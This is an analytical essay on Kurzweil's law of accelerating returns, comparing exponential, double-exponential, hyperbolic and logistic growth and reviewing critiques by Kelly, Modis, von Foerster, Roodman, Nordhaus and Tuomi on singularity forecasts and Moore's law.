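# Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns and the Case Against Extrapolating Exponential Trends

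## Kurzweil's claim and the growth curves in dispute

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues that biological evolution and technology both accelerate because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. His critics rarely deny that computing has improved very quickly, but they doubt that the pace can last or that anyone can use a chart of past growth to predict when something dramatic will happen.

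Kurzweil made his career building machines that read print and recognise speech. In a talk summarised in Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he explained that he began plotting trends because an inventor has to design for the year in which a product ships. Kurzweil (2001) set out his general theory in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the future will move at today's speed (the "intuitive linear" view), when the speed itself has been rising exponentially since life began. He calls the climax of this process the singularity, meaning change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. Others had described similar ideas before him. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching an "essential singularity", I. J. Good had predicted in the 1960s an "intelligence explosion" of machines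 designing better machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had combined the two ideas under the word "singularity" by 1993.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he kept that date and set the singularity at 2045. Neither of these famous dates appears in his 2001 essay. The nearest equivalent there is a prediction that machine thinking will overtake all biological human thinking in raw calculations per second "before 2030".

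Kurzweil has not changed his date since. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats "around 2045". In an interview with Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he was keeping that date, though he said the 2029 milestone would probably come early. A Hungarian news item from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reports that he still stands by his old forecasts.

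### Twenty thousand years in a century

In the essay, Kurzweil predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. To get this figure, he assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

His figure comes out if one counts each decade at the rate it has reached by its end. The first decade then runs at 2 times the rate of 2000, the second at 4 times, the tenth at 1,024 times:

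10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This count is a little high because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from year 0 to year 100, which is (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used the closing-rate count throughout. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil, by his own account, agreed about the amount of work but replied that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. The closing-rate count also gives 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100), while smooth doubling gives about 30. In the 2005 talk he put progress over the next 90 calendar years at 10,000 years, and the closing-rate count gives 10,220. Applied backwards, the count makes the twentieth century worth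 just under 20 years at the pace of 2000. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the same figure, but the 2001 essay gives 25, which fits neither count.

These differences in counting do the claim little harm, since 14,800 years of progress would be as startling as 20,000. The assumed doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the century brings about 900 years of progress. The years since 2000 have barely tested the claim. If the rate grows smoothly and doubles every ten years, the first 26 years should have brought about 73 years of progress, or half of one percent of the century's total, while the 2090s alone should bring half of it.

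Kurzweil adds in a parenthesis that the acceleration is also growing exponentially. He leaves this out of his best-known figure, 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, so that figure is based on the slower of the two growth curves he believes in.

### Five ways to grow

People on both sides of this argument use "exponential" loosely, often for anything that gets steep. The table below distinguishes five curves. Each starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a decade, and t is time in decades.

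| Growth | Equation | t = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Exponential | y = 2^t | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | y = 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8 | 32,768 | about 9 × 10^307 |
| Hyperbolic | y = 2 / (2 − t) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | none | none | none |
| Logistic (ceiling 10) | y = 10 / (1 + 9 × (4/9)^t) | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.97 |

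Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. In double exponential growth, the exponential rate itself rises exponentially with time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the level already reached. In the example, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out like an exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. It is steepest at its inflection point, half the ceiling, which it reaches after about 27 years in this example.

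Two measurements, one at the start and one after ten years, would fit all five curves. Even after fifteen years, the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 4 percent, which is within the error of most data on technology.

Only the hyperbola has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. The easiest way to see this is to time the successive doublings:

- On the exponential every doubling takes 10 years, so a hundred doublings take a thousand years.
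- On the hyperbola the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 20 years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... adds up to 20. After that date the equation gives no usable value.
- On the double exponential the doublings also come faster and faster: 10 years, then 5.8, 4.2, 3.2. But they do not shrink fast enough to fit into any finite span. The first n doublings take 10 × log2(n + 1) years, which grows without limit as n does.

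A linear quantity takes longer to double each time, and the logistic curve levels off after a little more than three doublings. The double exponential grows very fast but still has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil's preferred curve for computing is a double exponential. The formula he fits to twentieth-century machines gives about 10^58 calculations per second for a thousand dollars in 2100.

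Kurzweil acknowledges in the essay that the singularity will look like a rupture to people living through it, but that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Readers could easily take the word "singularity" to mean the opposite. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces Vinge's term to mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity.

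It is easy to confuse one growth curve with another. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his own book, the historian Michael Bess interprets Kurzweil as predicting a doubling in fourteen years, another in seven, "and so on". If each interval is half the one before, the intervals add up to 28 years, so a process that began in 2000 reaches infinity in 2028. That growth is hyperbolic, and predicting it would indeed be absurd. But fourteen and seven years could instead be the times needed for two successive blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years' progress at the initial rate. If the rate doubles each decade, the first two blocks take 12.5 and 6.6 years, close to Bess's figures, and the next two take 4.5 and 3.4. These intervals also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the first two intervals are not enough to distinguish this growth from hyperbolic growth.

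### The knee that is not there

Kurzweil often suggests that the shape of the curve determines where the singularity falls, even though the curve never becomes vertical. In the essay, he describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, and both there and in the 2005 book he writes of a "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive.

Within weeks of the book's publication, the blogger amitp (2005) made the obvious reply in *singularity is near*: "Exponential curves do not have knees." Because 2^(t + s) = 2^s × 2^t, moving along an exponential in time has the same effect as multiplying its height by a constant. A later stretch therefore looks exactly like an earlier one when the chart is redrawn with a taller axis. The curve does appear to bend on a linear chart, but the place where it bends depends on where the chart stops. If the curve doubles every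 decade, it always reaches one eighth of its final height thirty years before the right-hand edge and gains half its height in the last ten years. The 1990s look steep on a chart that ends in 2000 but almost flat on one that ends in 2050, where they lie at about 3 percent of full height.

Kurzweil likes the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The amounts stay manageable for the first half of the board but bankrupt the emperor in the second. Kurzweil adds that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings by 2001, which put them at about the middle of the board. But an open-ended exponential has no middle because, unlike a chessboard with 64 squares, it has no fixed end.

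Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that anyone who plots exponential growth up to the present will find the near-vertical part at the present. Observers a century ago would have found it in their own time, and observers a thousand years from now will find it in theirs. On this argument, the singularity is an artefact of looking back from the curve's latest point. Kelly illustrated this with pictures borrowed from Philip Winston. When the curve is extended by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section, and a new steep stretch appears at the end.

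Kelly's second piece of evidence was Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", on which milestones from the origin of life to the computer fall along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The writer Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, and the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly mistook the straight line for exponential growth, which makes a straight line only when the time axis is evenly spaced. The chart plots the wait for the next milestone against the time before the present, so a straight line of this sort means that each wait is about the same fraction of the time still left before "now". The waits therefore shrink towards nothing as "now" approaches, which is the behaviour of a hyperbola, with its asymptote at whatever date the person drawing the chart takes as the present. Kelly's conclusion still holds despite the mistake, since Benjamin Franklin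 would have found the singularity in 1800 if he had drawn the chart that year.

In his May 2006 reply, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) concedes several points. He agrees that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes should not be extended. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and says the chart was only meant to show that milestones had come faster. He also agrees that the singularity is not a discrete event. He says his metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, not the point of infinite density inside it. The event horizon is the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see, and nothing is infinite there.

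Kurzweil still claims that a smooth curve can have abrupt consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million. Both increases are three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed the world.

That is a good answer to the charge that he expects infinity, and it avoids the problem that an exponential curve has no knee. But the special moment then depends on where the curve crosses a level that matters for other reasons, such as the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil's dates do come from such crossings. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the derivation of 2045 as an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. The 2005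 book puts machine intelligence in 2045 at about a billion times the power of all human brains when it was written, but the curve can't determine why the threshold should be a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion.

Kelly also appears to have conceded a point. In early 2026, a reader commented under a Substack version of his essay that phase transitions, in which the rules of a system change abruptly while the underlying quantity moves smoothly, have nothing to do with how steep a curve is. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the black-hole horizon with the intelligence explosion, and allowed that such a transition could come "any day now". The objection therefore removes an argument for a particular date but gives no reason to think that no such transition will happen.

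Kurzweil also has a defence for the looseness of his thresholds. He wrote in 2001 that if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he had assumed, his forecast slips by about 9 years. A millionfold error delays it by 17 years and a billionfold error by about 24. (With a plain doubling every year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years; the double exponential shortens them.) Such errors matter little only because he assumes this kind of curve. If growth were linear, a thousandfold error would mean waiting roughly a thousand times as long, and on an S-curve with its ceiling below the threshold, computing would never reach it.

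The dispute is therefore about what is measured, what drives its growth and what could stop it. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress is weak on the first point, because nobody can measure "years of progress". Calculations per second per dollar can be measured, but exponential growth in that quantity need not mean exponential growth in anything people value. The driver determines which equation applies. A constant growth rate gives an exponential, a rate that rises over time can give a double exponential, and a rate that rises with the level reached gives a hyperbola, which has a real asymptote. Kurzweil proposes better tools and growing budgets as the drivers.

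Kurzweil and his critics partly agree about what could stop exponential growth. Kurzweil grants that every paradigm, his word for a method of solving a technical problem, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out. He expected the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019. His long exponential is a chain of such curves, each starting as the last one flattens, and he wrote in 2001 that the limits of matter and energy would not constrain the chain this century. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, doubts that the chain can avoid flattening too. He places the knee, which a pure exponential lacks, where an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it had resembled, with only about a tenfold increase still to come.

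## The feedback model behind accelerating returns

Kurzweil turned his two drivers, better tools and growing budgets, into equations in a sidebar to the 2001 essay. He used them to explain the growth curve, which he mostly reads off charts in the rest of the essay. The two main quantities are V, the power of computing in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.

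### Better tools, then bigger budgets

Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, because engineers use the computers they have to design the next ones. Together these assumptions make the growth of knowledge proportional to the knowledge that already exists:

dW/dt = aW

The left side is the speed at which knowledge grows, and a is a constant. The solution is W = W0 e^(at), where W0 is the starting stock and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth. If a is 0.05, knowledge grows by about 5 percent a year and doubles every 14 years. Kurzweil gets the same result and calls it a "regular Moore's Law", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. (He counts knowledge from zero, which strictly leaves it at zero for ever, since a world with no knowledge has no computers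 to learn with. A starting stock repairs this.)

He wanted more than an exponential, because he believed that the doubling time of computing had itself shrunk over the twentieth century. So he added N, the spending on computation, and let it grow exponentially at a rate k. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total computation the world can buy, which is spending times power per unit of cost:

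dW/dt = a e^(kt) W

Here his algebra goes wrong. With simpler letters for his constants, the formula he prints is

V = A × (b^(ct))^(dt)

and he describes it as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals A × b^(cd t²). The exponent grows with the square of time, which means that the growth rate rises in a straight line: it is twice as high after 20 years as after 10, and three times as high after 30. A double exponential needs time in the exponent of an exponent, as in b^(c^t). Kurzweil put his brackets in the wrong place.

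His own equation, solved correctly, does give him what he wanted. Dividing both sides by W leaves the proportional growth rate of knowledge on the left and a e^(kt) on the right, so the growth rate rises exponentially. Adding up the growth from time 0 to time t gives

W = W0 exp((a/k)(e^(kt) − 1))

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. This is a true double exponential. With a = 0.05 and spending growing at 3 percent a year, knowledge multiplies 48-fold in 40 years, against 7.4-fold if spending stays flat. In a century it multiplies about 65 trillion-fold. If one chooses the constants in the printed formula so that it agrees after 40 years, it falls short by a factor of about 2,000 after 100.

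The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he made them with a different formula, his fitted curve for twentieth-century machines, 10^(6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11), where t is the number of years since 1900. This curve has exactly the form of the corrected solution, so its k is 1.2 percent a year.

In the model, k is the growth rate of spending on computation, and it is hard to believe that spending grew so slowly in the century when the computer was invented. Under the model, if spending had grown by 5 percent a year, the growth rate of computing power would have risen about 150-fold over the century, but on Kurzweil's fitted curve it rises 3.4-fold. Either the curve is wrong or the feedback is weaker than he assumed.

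### The exponent that decides

A single extra parameter can make the feedback weaker or stronger:

dW/dt = a × W^p

The exponent p sets how much existing knowledge speeds up the creation of new knowledge. When knowledge doubles, the amount added per year is multiplied by 2^p. Kurzweil assumes p = 1, so the yearly addition also doubles. At p = 0.5 it rises by only 41 percent, as one would expect if researchers find the easy ideas first. At p = 1.5 it nearly triples, which could happen if each new idea combines with many old ones.

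The table shows knowledge over time when a = 0.05 and W0 = 1, so all three cases initially grow at 5 percent a year.

| p | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 39 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | infinite |

The proportional growth rate at any moment is a × W^(p − 1). At p = 0.5, the rate halves to 2.5 percent a year by year 40 and keeps falling. Weak feedback therefore slows the growth of knowledge but sets no ceiling on it, unlike an S-curve. At p = 1, the rate stays at 5 percent. Above p = 1, growth is hyperbolic, and with these starting values the asymptote is 1/((p − 1)a) years away, which is 20 years for p = 2, 40 years for p = 1.5, 200 years for p = 1.1 and 2,000 years for p = 1.01.

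Steady exponential growth therefore requires p to be exactly 1. If p is 1.01 rather than 0.99, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, yet after 40 years the two curves are only 4 percent apart. Nobody could tell which exponent is right by looking at the curve, so economists have tried to measure the returns to research directly.

The result is no less sensitive to p when budgets grow. If p is below 1, spending that grows exponentially at rate k eventually produces only plain exponential growth in knowledge, at rate k/(1 − p). For example, if spending grows at 3 percent a year and p = 0.5, knowledge growth settles at 6 percent a year. If p is above 1, the extra spending only makes the asymptote arrive sooner. Kurzweil's double exponential appears only at p = 1.

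In his essay, Kurzweil calls it "conservative" to make computing power proportional to knowledge. The feedback may be stronger, because innovations usually multiply power instead of adding to it. A better circuit, more efficient wiring and a processor that overlaps its instructions each improve a computer by their own factor, and the factors multiply.

Suppose he is right, and every unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor. Knowledge still grows at a speed proportional to V, so the growth rate of V is now proportional to V itself:

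dV/dt = hV², which gives V = V0 / (1 − hV0 t)

This is a hyperbola (p = 2), and it reaches infinity at t = 1/(hV0) even if spending does not grow. Kurzweil does not seem to have noticed that this version of the model, which he considers more realistic, contradicts his statement in the same essay that growth rates stay finite.

### Doomsday in November 2026

An exponent of about 2 also comes out of the best-known hyperbolic fit to human history. Students of populations often assume that crowding slows growth, which produces the S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science*, argued that humans may be different because they communicate. People form coalitions and play against nature as a team, so a larger population may be better at staying alive. The three, all on the electrical engineering staff of the University of Illinois, let growth per head rise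 with the number of people. They then fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, with a stated uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The curve missed the data by about 7 percent on average. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

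The formula nevertheless fit the historical data well. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They considered their own position better still, because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That figure is correct for calendar time but very misleading about growth. By their own formula, population had doubled fewer than five times in the 1,958 years of data and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

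The reasoning behind such a curve is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer worked on this loop in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Kremer compared ideas about technology that the economy itself produces with population figures going back a million years.

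Simple assumptions are enough to get p = 2. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. If nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, population grows as fast as technology allows. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size.

The last link, from higher output to more people, broke in the twentieth century. As countries grew richer, their death rates fell and then their birth rates fell too, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Better technology kept raising output, but families used the gains to live better instead of having more children. By Roodman's figures, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) attributes the formula's failure to this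 slowdown.

For decades the formula's failure was hard to see in the population count. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still higher in 1994 than the formula predicted. The failure would have been visible much sooner in the growth rate. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 percent a year, a rate the world had never reached.

After that, the gap between the formula's results and the actual population grew quickly. For the middle of 2023, the formula gives 54 billion people, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses is 8.06 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion.

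Yakovenko's refit, with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, supports the original claim, but only for a shorter period. He plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. From the eighteenth century to about 2000, the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, so von Foerster's date was not an accident of the data available in 1960. But a different and much slower curve fits the eleven thousand years before 1700. Around that date the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster and colleagues treated at least two growth processes as one when they fitted a single curve to two millennia.

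After 2000 the population data depart from the line. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but his equation puts the peak at the old asymptote by construction, so the date is more an assumption than a finding. The height also looks doubtful, because it is only 2 percent above the 2023 figure, and a population growing at about half its 1968 rate would grow that much in roughly two years.

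### An economic explosion in 2047

Population growth has slowed, but the world economy has kept growing, and Roodman, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether output still follows a hyperbola. He preferred output over population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. His series for gross world product, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. A hyperbolic curve fits this series very well.

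Earlier fits of this kind used one smooth curve for all of history. Roodman added chance to the equation, so that random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, alter the simulated economy's later path. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but the fitted model still makes it almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model's median year for this explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance of no explosion at 1 in 10^69.

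Those odds assume that the equation is right, as Roodman says in a footnote, and his own test of it against history counts against it. He fitted the model only to the data before a given date, used it to predict the figure for the next date, and repeated this for 14 dates. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model predicted, and the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of its predictions. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to its predictions.

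If the model's structure were right, its errors should fall randomly in both directions, but for three decades they have fallen in the same direction. Its central curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. The 16-year margin around 2047 is far too narrow to reflect real-world uncertainty.

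Roodman also argues that standard economics contains the same loop, which is a better argument than the fit. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output and invests it in all four, raising each factor to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation each factor gains 4 units and reaches 6, and output reaches 36. After one more generation each factor is at 42 and output is at 1,764. In each generation, every factor gains the square of its own level, so p = 2 again.

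Robert Solow's growth model avoids the explosion because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, unaffected by the economy. Solow disliked the alternative, joking that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and another to say that it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But a fixed rate of technical progress is also an odd assumption, since richer societies spend more on research.

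Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, so real growth comes in finite steps, which cannot add up to infinity by a fixed date. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He also allows that technological progress may have a limit, and that nobody can tell whether the recent slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". He concludes that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could shoot up or crash, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a date.

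### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, searched the national accounts for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. He argues that faster computers do not necessarily make the economy grow faster, because people also need food, energy and labour. The effect depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of total costs and eventually dominates production. If it is below 1, the cheap input's share shrinks, and the scarce inputs limit growth.

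Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated the first case with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital (computers, software and the like) that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even as the workers' share of income falls towards zero.

This growth, which Nordhaus calls "unbounded", is double exponential rather than hyperbolic. Once information capital has almost entirely replaced labour, his equation for capital has the same form as Kurzweil's corrected one, with the 10 percent yearly improvement in place of the growth in spending. A double exponential is finite at every date, so he has to define the singularity's arrival by a threshold, which he sets at economic growth of 20 percent a year.

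He then derived six signs that production should show on the way there and looked for them in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Close to 1, and the data cannot settle on which side |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Fails | Growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
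| Rising share of capital in national income | Passes weakly | On trend, reaches the critical 80 percent around 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fails | The overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Passes weakly | More than a century from dominance |
| Rapid productivity growth outside information technology, which would reveal gains that the statistics miss | Fails | No broad acceleration up to 2014 |

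A separate test on consumer spending also produced evidence against the singularity. Households have tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their budgets on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which slows growth a little.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. The final version of his paper, Nordhaus (2021), appeared under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls that conclusion tentative and says the tests can provide early warnings. The economist Robin Hanson, who had done his own long-run study of world output, responded to an earlier version in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He saw the results as reason to reject the model itself, because four of its six predictions had the wrong sign.

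The productivity result is the strongest of the six because it measures the thing that is supposed to accelerate and agrees with the low readings that Roodman's model has failed to predict since 1990. The two dates a century away deserve less trust. Nordhaus got the year 2100 by assuming that capital's share would keep rising at a constant 0.47 percentage points a year. In the model he was testing, the share rises faster as capital growth picks up, at least until it nears the critical level. This is what Kurzweil calls the "intuitive linear" view, and if the model is right, the wait will be shorter than the linear projection suggests.

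The tests are also better at detecting a slow takeover by information capital than a sudden one. If growth changed only after machines could do research unaided, the national accounts might look normal until shortly before then. The productivity and income data in the 2017 version stop in 2014 and 2015, so its results cannot reflect any effects of AI since then.

Twelve thousand years of acceleration can be consistent with half a century of sluggish productivity growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000. He argues that the demographic transition, together with growth models in which the economy produces its own technology, can explain both patterns. Growth could feed on itself while extra output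 supported more people, who in turn produced more ideas. Once families stopped having more children as their incomes rose, growth in the leading economies became steady.

On this account, the hyperbola fitted the past because population grew with output and more people produced more ideas. It stopped fitting when population no longer grew with output, and would fit again only if something else that produces ideas did. Alexander suggests that AI might, since money could buy more AI systems to do research.

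## A century of computing as evidence

World output is only indirect evidence for a law about technology, because an economy can stagnate while its machines improve. Kurzweil takes most of his evidence from computing, where he can measure progress in a single unit. For the 2001 essay, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, on 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

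The machines belong to five paradigms. The earliest are electromechanical calculators like those that tabulated the 1890 US census. Later machines used relays (switches operated by electromagnets), then vacuum tubes, then individual transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but price-performance had been rising for decades before anyone made one. Kurzweil therefore expects it to keep rising after Moore's law ends.

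Kurzweil's data points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

The double exponential he fitted to these machines starts at about one calculation a day for $1,000 in 1900 and reaches 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Steady exponential growth between those two levels would mean a doubling every 2.1 years. He estimates that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his accelerating curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2023, whereas growth at the century's average rate would take until 2048.

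### Four successions

The standard objection is that exponential growth always meets a limit. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil answers that technology does not use up the resources it needs to grow, because tools keep improving and changing markets keep giving inventors new problems. He counts "at least four" occasions in computing when a new paradigm replaced one that was levelling off.

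The five computing paradigms of the last century provide only four successions from which to infer a law, and continuing the trend through this century might take about five more. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to predict from a short record when one knows nothing else. After four successes in four tries, the rule puts the chance that the next succession works at 5 in 6 and the chance that the next five all work at 1 in 2.

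We also know which technologies might come next. Kurzweil's sixth paradigm was the three-dimensional circuit, possibly built from carbon nanotubes, and he also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes his assurance that some other technology would take over from silicon around 2020 "without missing a beat". That has not happened. Manufacturers do stack memory chips in layers, a modest form of three-dimensional circuit, but the processors that run today's AI are still silicon integrated circuits.

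One could call these specialised processors the sixth paradigm. But if any improvement large enough to keep the curve rising counts as a new paradigm, the chain of paradigms can never break, and its past successes are no evidence about its future. The choice of examples is also a problem. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* says the 2005 book's many logarithmic charts look cherry-picked, since plenty of technologies have not followed the law. The book would be unlikely to include a chart of a technology that levelled off and had no successor.

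Modis replies more directly that the curve enclosing a chain of S-curves is itself an S-curve. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four bursts over three centuries, and the Italian railways, which spread in three waves.

In Modis's model, the small S-curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. He uses this to estimate how much growth remains. If products that used to last three years now last one, the technology behind them is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil also says that paradigms are getting shorter, but he takes this as evidence of acceleration, while Modis would take it as a sign that growth is close to ending.

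The lengths alone are not enough to decide this, since Modis assumes the large S-curve to interpret them. His examples also have obvious limits, since there are only so many stable elements and Italy has only so much room for railways. Computing must have a physical limit too, but Kurzweil never denied that. Modis shows that a chain of S-curves can level off, but not that computing is close to doing so.

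### Tuomi's case against Moore's law

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi attacked the law differently, arguing that it had no end in sight because it had never been valid.

In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted five points and concluded that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He made this original version of his claim to show that integrated circuits would be cheap. Early critics argued against these circuits by multiplying the failure risks of all the transistors on a chip. But as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains, a defect takes up space and can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once, so making two side by side is hardly riskier than making one.

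Tuomi shows how the claim then changed. In 1975 Moore switched from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones and predicted a doubling every two years. Others shortened the period to 18 months, a figure Moore denied giving, and then applied it to processing power, whole computers and prices. These are separate claims, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The dates are flexible too. A chart could place a 16-kilobit memory chip at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, when sales peaked. Shifting points by seven years can make a rather uneven trend look straight. Kurzweil's chart of famous machines raises the same concern, since someone had to choose the machines and a year and price for each.

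Intel's transistor counts grew unevenly. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and about every 54 months from the first Pentium to the Pentium II. They then rose sharply, largely because Intel moved memory onto the same chip as the processor.

But the two-year rule was fairly accurate over the whole period. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives about 52 million in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million, while doubling it every 18 months gives nearly 1.5 billion. Tuomi's figures refute the popular 18-month version of Moore's law and any idea that progress was smooth, but they fit Moore's own 1975 estimate of two years to within 25%.

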